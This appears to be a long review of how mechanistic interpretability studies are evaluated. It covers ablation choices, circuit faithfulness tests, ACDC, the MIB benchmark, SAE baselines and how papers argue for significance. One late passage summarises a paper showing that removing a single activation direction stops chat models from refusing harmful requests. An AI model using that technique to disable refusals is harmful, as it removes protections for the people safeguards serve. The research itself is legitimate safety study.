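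Whether a circuit counts as correct can depend on how its connections are ablated. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings were known exactly. In an earlier study, three automated methods had failed to recover the supposedly correct circuit. One connection in that circuit carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, but replacing its activity with that from another input changes nothing. The earlier study defined the correct circuit using the first kind of ablation, while the three methods used or approximated the second. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

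A reviewer therefore can't conclude that a circuit with 95% faithfulness is better than one with 87% if the two studies used different ablations. It is more useful to ask the authors to explain their choice of ablation and report how the score changes under one or two reasonable alternatives. They can do this without finding a new circuit, and a large change would show which claims they have to narrow.

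### Comparing a circuit with chance

A faithfulness score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a random part of the model would achieve. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues ran three strict tests on six circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the examples (between 40% and 60%) and worse on the rest.
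- **Independence:** after the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researcher has just added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits hard-coded into small models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
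| Continuing a repeated sequence, in a two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Python result is unclear because the paper counts the circuit as minimal in its main text but reports in an appendix that many of the circuit's connections do no better than random ones.

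The IOI circuit did better than the model on only 24% of examples. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness, even though every head had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test. That test was more lenient and did not examine individual connections, so whether a circuit counts as minimal depends on the definition.

Although the circuit failed the strict tests, it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is strong evidence that it reflects real structure in the model.

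Measuring how much performance drops when a circuit is removed was a less reliable test. For the two GPT-2 circuits, ablating the circuit changed performance more than ablating the entire model. This happened when the researchers replaced the original activity with activity from altered sentences, but not when they set it to zero. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit does the whole task.

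A circuit passes the strict equivalence and independence tests if the researcher finds no significant difference or relationship, so too little data could let a bad circuit through. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

### When several explanations get perfect scores

Even a perfect score would not prove that an explanation is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (ICLR 2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

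A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1, but not both. It could also check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a simple logical operation that matched its activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

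They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and intervening on neurons to find ones that behaved like its steps. They tried two algorithms and found a perfect match for both, with 159 different matches in total.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

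It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so many circuits can get them all right by coincidence, whereas a test on thousands of varied sentences should rule out more. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that somebody needs to show that it does. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

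They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a model, two explanations that work equally well may both be good enough. Authors who claim to have found the one algorithm a model uses need stronger evidence, because they must also rule out the alternatives.

One way to rule out more of them is to test the intermediate steps as well as the output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, which ICML published in 2025, propose four tests for this:

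| | One step at a time | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation predict the model's internal state? | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Does the model's answer stay the same when the explanation replaces that part of the model? | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each test gives an error rate, the share of inputs on which the answer is no. The second column is necessary because small errors can add up. If ten steps each fail on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on half of all inputs.

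The authors applied the tests to a small transformer they had trained on a logic puzzle. The model reads ten conditions, such as "x or not y", and decides whether any choice of true and false for five variables satisfies them all. It was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first layer reads the conditions, and that 34 neurons in the second layer check different combinations of true and false. If any of these neurons fires strongly, the model answers yes.

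They compared two descriptions of what makes each neuron fire:

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about the neurons' states | Changes the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A simple list of combinations | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| A more complex set of rules | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple description reproduced the model's answers better but predicted what happened inside the model much less accurately. A reviewer who looked only at the output would have chosen the less accurate account of the mechanism.

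These error rates depend on the researchers' choices too. Palumbo and colleagues got the low figures in the last column only by setting each firing neuron to an artificially high value. Without this, the explanation changed the model's answer on 13.5% of inputs with the simple description and 24.9% with the complex one.

They also tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition. It matched perfectly on the test set when they treated two internal states as equal if both led to the same later results. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place and required an exact match, the error rate was 100%. The first definition sensibly ignores differences that don't affect the answer, but this also makes the test less able to detect a wrong explanation of the internal steps.

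### The case against asking for one number

In much of machine learning, reviewers can use public benchmarks to see quickly whether a new method beats the old ones. Interpretability has no comparable benchmark for explanations. The closest is *MIB* (2025), which has a private test set. It ranks methods for finding circuits and other structures, so a case study of one behaviour doesn't naturally fit on its leaderboard.

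A reviewer who demands a single number can reward the wrong work. In the IOI paper, the simpler baseline circuit had a smaller faithfulness gap than the proposed circuit, but it lacked the backup and negative name movers and did worse on most of the completeness tests. Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have left out those heads, which are among the paper's most interesting discoveries.

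Authors under pressure to improve a score can also do so easily without improving the explanation. They can add components until the circuit is nearly the whole model, choose a favourable ablation, or study an unusually simple behaviour. The problem would remain even if everyone agreed on a standard score, since researchers could tune their work to a few familiar tasks. MIB includes two tasks that nobody had studied in this way, partly to guard against such tuning.

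These are good reasons to reject a single score as the test of a paper, but authors still need to measure something. Attention patterns and example sentences are easy to select, and people easily find a story that fits a few examples. An author who has looked at 144 heads will probably find one that appears to do almost any given task. Reviewers are right to be suspicious of a paper that offers only a handful of diagrams.

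### Qualitative evidence that others can check

A description of what a head does is useful evidence if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition of mechanistic interpretability that requires this, and also requires explanations to refer to real parts of the model. Wang and colleagues tested several of their descriptions in this way:

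| Description | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers copy the name they attend to | Pass names through the head's weights and see whether the same name is among the top five outputs | Over 95% for each name mover, under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name movers push that name down | Repeat the test with the head's output reversed | 98%, compared with 12% for an average head |
| More attention to a name means more support for it | Compare attention and output on 500 sentences | Correlation above 0.81 |
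| Duplicate-token heads find repeated words | Run them on random sequences of tokens | Strong attention to the earlier copy |

The comparison with an average head is essential because if most heads copied names 95% of the time, the first result would not distinguish name movers from other heads. The random sequences show that the duplicate-token heads respond to repetition even without names or grammar.

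Wang and colleagues also listed checks they had skipped for lack of time. For the duplicate-token heads, they had not examined whether the weights detect matching words or whether they copy information about position. A reviewer could reasonably ask for either check, because both test a specific claim in the paper and neither requires a new model or task.

Other researchers can also check such descriptions. In the IOI paper, adding a sentence about Mary lowered the logit difference by about 2.3. A reader later tested a smaller change on 128 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether one modifier was the right name or a neutral word. Using the name lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average and reduced the share of sentences on which the model preferred the right name from 95.4% to 94.5%. The effect was statistically significant but small, so a good explanation would have to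 account for why some repetitions matter much more than others.

Authors can make this kind of evidence more convincing by showing randomly chosen examples next to the clearest ones and writing down their predictions before running the experiment. They can also run the same test where the explanation should fail. In the card-shuffling dispute, this check showed that the successful predictions had proved little.

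## What should a circuit study be compared against?

The right comparison depends on what a paper claims. If a paper proposes a new method, reviewers can ask for a table comparing the method with older ones on the same tasks. An explanation, though, rarely has an obvious competitor. When Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, there was no established rival account, so a reviewer who wanted one would have had to invent it.

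"Where are the baselines?" can be a request for any of four comparisons:

| Comparison | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| A random circuit of the same size | These components matter more than others would |
| The same analysis on an untrained network | The result depends on something the model learned |
| A rival discovery method | The new method finds better circuits |
| A simpler tool for the same job | The technique is worth using in practice |

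A case study can use random circuits and untrained networks as controls even if nobody has proposed another explanation. It can also be compared with rival methods and simpler tools, but its explanation isn't false just because one of them performs better.

### Turning circuit discovery into an algorithm

By 2023 researchers had traced several circuits by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used these circuits to test an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). They divided the usual workflow into three steps: choose a behaviour, prompts and a metric; decide how finely to divide the model; and patch repeatedly to remove everything unnecessary. ACDC automates only the last step, and a researcher still has to work out what the remaining components do.

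ACDC works as follows:

1. Start with the whole model and choose a threshold.
2. Begin at the output and take the connections that feed into it, one at a time.
3. Replace the activity on that connection with its activity on an altered prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour.
4. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical.
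5. If the divergence rises by less than the threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
6. Work back towards the input, repeating this for every component that still matters.

Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0.01:

| Connection | Divergence before | Divergence without it | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Delete |
| B | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.046 | Keep |
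| C | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.007 | Delete |

The final divergence, 0.011, is above the threshold because the threshold limits the damage from each deletion, not the total damage. Small errors from thousands of deletions could add up to a large one, so the authors still have to check the finished circuit.

The order of the tests can also affect which circuit ACDC finds. In the earlier example of a copier and its backup, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the results in one of their experiments.

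### Marking the algorithm against earlier circuits

Conmy and colleagues adapted two pruning methods as rivals. Researchers usually prune networks to make them smaller or faster, so neither method was originally meant to explain anything:

- **Subnetwork Probing (SP)** learns which components to keep by balancing performance against the number kept. The original version looked for a subnetwork from which a simple classifier could read linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier and trained SP to match the full model's output.
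- **Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP)** gives each head an importance score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Both methods originally replaced the removed activity with zeros. Conmy and colleagues made the comparison fairer by changing both methods to use activity from altered prompts, as ACDC does.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC and two other methods by checking how well they recovered five known circuits. Three were language model circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), completing Python documentation, and choosing a later year (Greater-Than). The other two were in tiny transformers compiled from known programs. A connection counted as correct if it was in the known circuit, and a good method would find most of the correct connections while including few others. ACDC did better than both of the others on IOI, Greater-Than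 and one of the compiled transformers.

In the best-known result, for Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the earlier circuit. If the Greater-Than circuit had 1,041 connections, as the IOI circuit does, 68 connections picked at random would include only about two of them, so ACDC did far better than chance. But the result doesn't show how many of the hand-found connections ACDC missed, because it could cover all five component types and still miss many connections.

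Hand-found circuits are also an unreliable standard for judging automated methods. Conmy and colleagues warned that these circuits probably include unnecessary connections and leave out more important ones. A method that correctly left out the IOI connections that Shi and colleagues later found to be dispensable would have scored lower. ACDC's agreement with hand-found circuits is weaker evidence than it seems, because ACDC imitates the way researchers find them. If patching causes an error in a researcher's circuit, it could cause the same error in ACDC's, and the two would still agree.

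Compiled transformers provide more reliable reference circuits, but ACDC did badly on them when it replaced activations with those from altered prompts. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros instead. The mismatch between ablations that Miller and colleagues found in a compiled transformer may explain the difference.

The choice of metric had a large effect too. When ACDC used logit difference as its metric on IOI, it missed the negative name movers, because removing them increases the logit difference. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds. An automated method can therefore miss some of the most surprising parts of a circuit, and the ACDC researchers could identify this omission only because earlier researchers had traced the circuit by hand.

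Conmy and colleagues' paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2023. That alone doesn't show whether the baselines persuaded its reviewers, but the reviewers could judge a comparison that the IOI paper could not have offered. Competing methods soon followed. *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Prakash (2024), presents attribution patching, a method from 2023, as a faster alternative to ACDC. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections from a few runs of the model, whereas ACDC tests connections one by one.

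### A benchmark with a random control

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark from ICML 2025, compares such methods on a wider range of tasks and models. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 small scores 92% on IOI but no more than 9% on any other task, so a benchmark limited to that model could have tested little besides IOI.

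One track tests methods for finding circuits. For each method, the researchers build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They measure faithfulness at each size and calculate the average distance from a perfect score of 1, so 0 is best. As a control, they build circuits by giving every connection a random importance score.

These are some of the results for IOI:

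| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching in several steps | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Information flow routes keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles another's input, without changing any activity to test the connection. It did much better than random circuits on GPT-2 small, hardly better on Gemma-2 and worse on Llama-3.1. A score of 0.68 would be hard to interpret without the random circuits for comparison. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to this method because MIB evaluates circuits using altered prompts, which the more successful methods in the table also use to find circuits.

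MIB partly avoids the problem of unreliable answer keys by including a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the connections, the best version of attribution patching scored 0.81 and random circuits scored 0.44. Patching each connection separately scored only 0.28, even though it had the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small. Success on that circuit, the most familiar in the field, is therefore weak evidence that a method works elsewhere. Patching connections separately is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the low score. It can also miss effects that depend on several connections at once.

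### Do SAE features beat ordinary neurons?

The benchmark's other track tests methods for locating a particular quantity inside a model. For example, a researcher might look for the part of the model's activity that stores the carried digit when it adds 17 and 25. If they have found it, replacing it with the same part from a run on 30 + 47, which involves no carrying, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

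One way to look for such a part is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sparse combination of features, in the hope that each feature is interpretable. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2 2B. At each word, each SAE describes the layer's 2,304 numbers using a few hundred features or fewer.

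The simplest baseline is to use the original numbers, which MIB calls neurons. The researchers used the same procedure to select the relevant neurons and the relevant SAE features. They also tested a supervised method, distributed alignment search, which learns new directions in the model's activity specifically for the quantity in question. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the expected answer, averaged over layers:

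| Quantity and model | Neurons | SAE features | Supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer to a science question, Gemma-2 | 63 | 54 | 76 |
| Position of the right answer to a science question, Llama-3.1 | 69 | 55 | 74 |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 | 52 | 41 | 52 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 63 | 64 | 75 |

SAE features did worse than neurons on most of the science and multiple-choice tests and about as well on facts about cities. This is a problem for case studies that build circuits from SAE features, because the features are supposed to be better units than neurons. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether neurons would have worked as well. But the result covers only publicly available SAEs and a few quantities, so better SAEs might still have an advantage.

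### What an untrained network can reveal

An untrained network is an awkward control for a circuit study because it lacks the behaviour to be explained. An untrained GPT-2 small, for example, does not favour "Mary". Conmy and colleagues worked around this, in a task where the model continues a repeated sequence, by running each discovery method on "reset" networks, which lack the abilities that come from training. They checked whether the method could still find a small circuit that matched the network's output. A method that can may also find circuits that don't exist.

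All the methods matched the trained networks much more closely than the reset ones, but HISP and SP also had some success on the reset networks, especially when they replaced activity with zeros. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these two methods were somewhat more likely to find spurious circuits. They could not have learned this from scores on the trained networks alone.

The same control was a bigger problem for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a short explanation of what activated each feature. To score the explanation, they gave the language model examples with some words marked and asked it to use the explanation to judge which markings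 were correct.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. In the smaller models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer transformers. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. The measure therefore detects some structure, but in many settings it can't show whether training produced it.

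Features from a random network can be easy to explain, probably because even a random network preserves some information about which word it received. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to explain even if the network does nothing useful with it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. Their evidence shows that a high average interpretability score is not enough to establish that the features are part of a learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

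Korznikov and colleagues used real trained models but made parts of the SAE random. In one baseline, the directions of the features stayed at their random starting values. In another, the inputs that activate each feature were fixed by random weights. A third allowed the directions to change, but only within a set distance of where they started. The researchers report these overall scores:

| Measure | Baselines with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
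|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps cast doubt on the measures, but the third baseline is less random than it sounds. Its features must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, so they can turn by up to 37°. A feature that starts orthogonal to a useful direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it (sin 37° ≈ 0.6). The SAE can learn a good deal within that limit, so good results from this baseline don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

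A test on artificial data avoids this difficulty because the right features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with some features appearing much more often than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly those that appeared most often. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well without finding the features that produced it. It is uncertain how closely this test resembles a language model, because nobody knows a language model's true features.

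### When a prompt does the job better

Some interpretability papers also claim that their techniques are useful for detecting concepts or controlling a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both claims in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. To test control, they tried to make the model mention a concept while answering an unrelated request. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made it zero.

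They tested detection by checking how reliably each method ranked passages containing the concept above those without it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Control (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
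| SAE feature chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Difference in means is very simple. The researcher averages the model's activity on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. The method was the best at detection and beat SAEs at control, though prompting was far better at control than either.

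The table also shows that bad labels caused much of the SAEs' failure at detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels, which were written automatically, were partly to blame for the SAEs' poor performance. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the SAE still had almost no advantage over counting words, and control didn't improve at all.

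In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to give SAEs a fairer test. They labelled features using the tags people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the best matches. On several of the sites' topics, SAEs then controlled the model about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, but prompting was still better.

This is good evidence that poor labels had held SAEs back, but the SAE and LoRA scores are not directly comparable. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used new ones that they had selected partly for how well they suited SAE features. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting is hard to match because developers train these models to follow instructions. They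 still see SAEs as useful for research, where the aim is to learn what a feature does.

For detection, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activity to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Some probes used SAE features and others used the original activity. To test whether someone who already had the ordinary methods would benefit from adding SAEs, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset and measured it on separate test data.

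With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no average benefit when data were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, they also did not help when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed from the training examples.

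Picking the method on validation data makes the test more convincing. SAEs did outperform baselines on some individual datasets, and reporting only those would have made them look successful. Kantamneni and colleagues also thought at first that SAEs were good at revealing faulty data and misleading correlations, but they got similar results without SAEs once they improved their baselines. A weak baseline can therefore be as misleading as none. However, they cite an earlier study in which SAEs were better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text) when labelled data were scarce.

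### Which case studies need these comparisons?

Reviewers have strong reason to demand baselines in papers about SAEs. An author who relies on interpretability scores should report the scores for a random network or a partly random SAE, and an author who claims practical control should compare the technique with a prompt. Interpretability researchers now make similar demands. Heap and colleagues recommend routine random controls, and Kantamneni and colleagues call for stronger baselines in practical tests. Their results show that such requests are reasonable, but they don't show how often reviewers make them.

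Most of these results don't affect the IOI paper or the modular addition study, because neither relies on SAE features or automatically written explanations. Both test what parts of the network do by changing its activity. Prompting is not a useful baseline for them. A prompt might make GPT-2 small choose "John", but that wouldn't explain why it normally prefers "Mary".

Circuit studies need controls suited to their claims. Wang and colleagues compared name mover heads with average heads, and Nanda and colleagues used the early stages of their network's training as a control. A random circuit of the same size is another control that is easy to run, and a reviewer can fairly ask for one whenever authors claim to have found the components that matter. Automated methods make it easier to check whether a circuit found by hand has left something out, although a disagreement doesn't show which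 circuit is wrong.

A rival explanation is hard to come up with, so a reviewer who asks for one should suggest what it might be. For example, a reviewer might suggest that the model tracks the name's position rather than the name itself. Authors can test this, as Wang and colleagues did by reversing the two signals separately.

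## How do authors argue that a narrow finding matters?

A correct and carefully controlled circuit study can still fail on significance, because reviewers also judge whether the finding is worth knowing. To argue that it is, authors can claim that a mechanism exists, that the mechanism is common, that their method works, or that the finding is useful. Each claim needs different evidence, and reviewers may object when authors prove one but write as if they had proved another.

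### One sentence, four claims

In the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues write that their work "provides evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible". Their evidence comes from one sentence pattern in a small model. These invented rewrites each make a more specific claim:

| Claim | The sentence rewritten | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
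| The mechanism exists | "GPT-2 small contains backup heads that copy a name when we ablate the heads that normally do so." | One example, checked well enough to rule out a mistake |
| It is common | "Language models often contain such backup heads." | Several tasks, and models from different families and training runs |
| The method works | "Path patching finds important heads more reliably than activation patching." | A comparison on the same tasks, preferably with known answers |
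| The finding is useful | "Knowing the circuit helps developers find sentences that fool the model." | A comparison with the simplest way to do the same job |

Wang and colleagues had good evidence for the first sentence, since they ablated the name movers and saw other heads take over, but they had little for the second. Their list of contributions says only that they identify useful techniques "through example", a claim that a single successful use can support. They found sentences that fool the model, but admitted that someone could have found them without the circuit.

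Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, cites the IOI paper as an existence proof of self-repair, a model's tendency to compensate when researchers ablate part of it. He considers one trustworthy example enough for an existence proof, even if the authors picked it for being striking. For a claim that something is common, he wants evidence from a wide range of contexts, and a hand-picked example would be misleading.

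An existence proof in one model can matter for work on others, even if the paper tests no second model and offers no application. The IOI paper found backup heads, which can mislead anyone who uses ablation because they take over when other heads are removed. Three years later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind still listed this kind of self-repair among the obstacles to fully reverse-engineering a model.

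But most mechanisms that exist are not worth a paper. Nanda considers results novel if they should change how confident readers are in claims they care about. He is usually uninterested when a method works in a standard setting where he expected it to. By this test, the discovery of the first backup heads was valuable, but a paper on a tenth circuit made of familiar heads would need to contain something else that readers didn't know.

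### Nanda's advice to authors

Nanda recommends building a paper around one to three specific claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. He says everything else should support those claims or move to an appendix. He bases this advice on supervising more than 20 papers, mostly in mechanistic interpretability.

Neel Nanda summarizes his own grokking paper as claiming that he and his coauthors fully reverse-engineered a tiny transformer, and that its circuit forms gradually, well before the sudden jump in test results. The first claim is about a single network that nobody uses. The second gave researchers a reason to care about it by correcting a common impression of grokking, a phenomenon many of them already found surprising.

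Nanda says stronger claims need stronger evidence, and advises authors to assume they have made a mistake and look for it. The best experiments give clearly different results depending on which explanation is true. He also prefers several different kinds of evidence to many similar experiments, which could all share a flaw.

In exploratory work, Nanda is sceptical of results with p-values that are not below 0.001, a stricter threshold than the 0.05 used in many fields. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. He cites a study of replications in psychology in which 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

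The stricter threshold makes sense for circuit studies. If a researcher tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and none has any real effect, about seven will still have p-values below 0.05 by chance (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). With a threshold of 0.001, the expected number is 0.14.

Predicting a result also makes it more convincing, but Nanda warns that a prediction can succeed for the wrong reasons. He came up with the matrix explanation of the card-shuffling network before seeing the key evidence and felt very confident when the evidence fitted. Researchers later found that the network worked differently.

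He complains that authors often show that a method gets decent results without showing that it beats the alternatives. Such results support the claim that the method works at all, but not that it is worth using. Authors also tend to put more effort into their own method than into the baselines, so he tells them to tune the baselines properly.

Nanda thinks better of papers that state their limitations up front, but he isn't sure whether this makes them easier or harder to publish. He says his advice is meant more for truth-seeking than for getting into conferences. He thinks reviewers like work that feels new and exciting but not too strange, and that they undervalue replications and negative results.

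As a compromise, he has the researchers he mentors spend most of a project on the best science they can do, then package it for a conference near the end. If the packaging makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo it before posting the preprint. A preprint can therefore differ from a submission even if no reviewer asked for a change.

Authors also have to explain why the finding matters to people outside their specialty. ICML's *Paper Writing Best Practices* tells authors to write for readers in the field who will care about the paper and describes the reviewer's job as modelling the typical reader. A typical ICML reader doesn't study circuits and may not see why backup heads are a problem unless the authors explain it.

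### A refusal paper and a circuit paper

Nanda illustrates his advice by explaining the purpose of each sentence in the abstract of a paper he co-wrote on how chat models refuse harmful requests. The paper reports that a single direction in a model's activity controls refusal, and that the model stops refusing if researchers remove that direction.

His general template for an abstract starts with an uncontroversial sentence that identifies the field, then states a problem that needs solving. The main contribution comes next, then the key evidence or further claims, with about one idea per sentence. The abstract ends with why the work matters and how strong the evidence is.

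The IOI abstract has almost the same structure. Wang and colleagues introduce mechanistic interpretability, point out that earlier work either studies simple behaviours in small models or describes larger models vaguely, and present their circuit. They then describe their three tests, admit remaining gaps in their explanation and end with the claim about large models. Nanda also recommends including a concrete result. The abstract gives the size of the circuit, but not how well it reproduces the model's behaviour.

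The two papers differ much more in how they argue for significance:

| | Nanda's case for the refusal paper | The IOI abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | One direction controls refusal | 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small does IOI |
| What is new | Convincing evidence for an especially interesting concept | The largest attempt of its kind, to the authors' knowledge |
| Evidence | Larger effects, more models and more practical tests than earlier work | Three tests that support the explanation but reveal gaps |
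| Why it matters | A cheap way to make models stop refusing | Evidence that researchers can understand large models |

Researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions, so the refusal paper's importance depended heavily on which concept it studied. They also knew fine-tuning could easily stop a model from refusing. Nanda therefore says the new part was using interpretability tools to stop refusals with so few resources, and concedes that it was "not quite for safety".

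Wang and colleagues could not make a similar argument, because getting GPT-2 small to choose between two names has little practical use. They relied on the circuit's size and on the hope of scaling up. Their circuit would be the largest only until someone found a larger one, and the hope of scaling up needed evidence from larger models. In their introduction, they call the backup heads the most surprising example of redundancy, but they don't mention them in the abstract. A sentence there about why backup heads complicate ablation would have made a more specific case for significance, and they already had the evidence for it.

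### Potts's answer to the sceptics

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a finding has to be useful. At the Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025, someone asked the panel how to interest other researchers who don't consider interpretability very useful. According to one attendee, a panellist joked that there was no need to convince anyone, and that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, and then every panellist conceded that the matter was more complicated.

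The same attendee thought the workshop had undervalued experts from other fields. One speaker had worked with two astronomers and three healthcare experts, who could recognise which explanations would be useful to them. A circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" has no obvious group of experts who would use it, so its practical value is harder to argue for.

A month later, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered the most common objections. He wrote the essay for a meeting of academic and industry researchers organised by Goodfire and Anthropic:

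| Objection | Potts's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can meaningfully interpret neural networks | People designed and built these systems, and biologists attempt something harder |
| Engineering needs results, not analysis | Deep causal theories lead to new techniques in engineering too |
| Interpretability is only analysis | The best techniques can also improve models |
| It has not improved models | It has, and examples go back to 2013 |
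| Simple methods with more computing power will always win | Interpretability can help researchers find simple methods that scale |
| It has not made AI safer | Largely true so far |

Potts's most relevant example for circuit researchers is induction heads. He says their discovery led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers. This is a good reason not to dismiss a component just because its first description has no application. But one success is little evidence of how often circuits lead to anything similar.

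Some of Potts's other evidence is less helpful for justifying circuit studies. He counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, and argues that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of this kind. Under a definition this broad, interpretability is almost bound to be useful, even if nobody ever uses a circuit.

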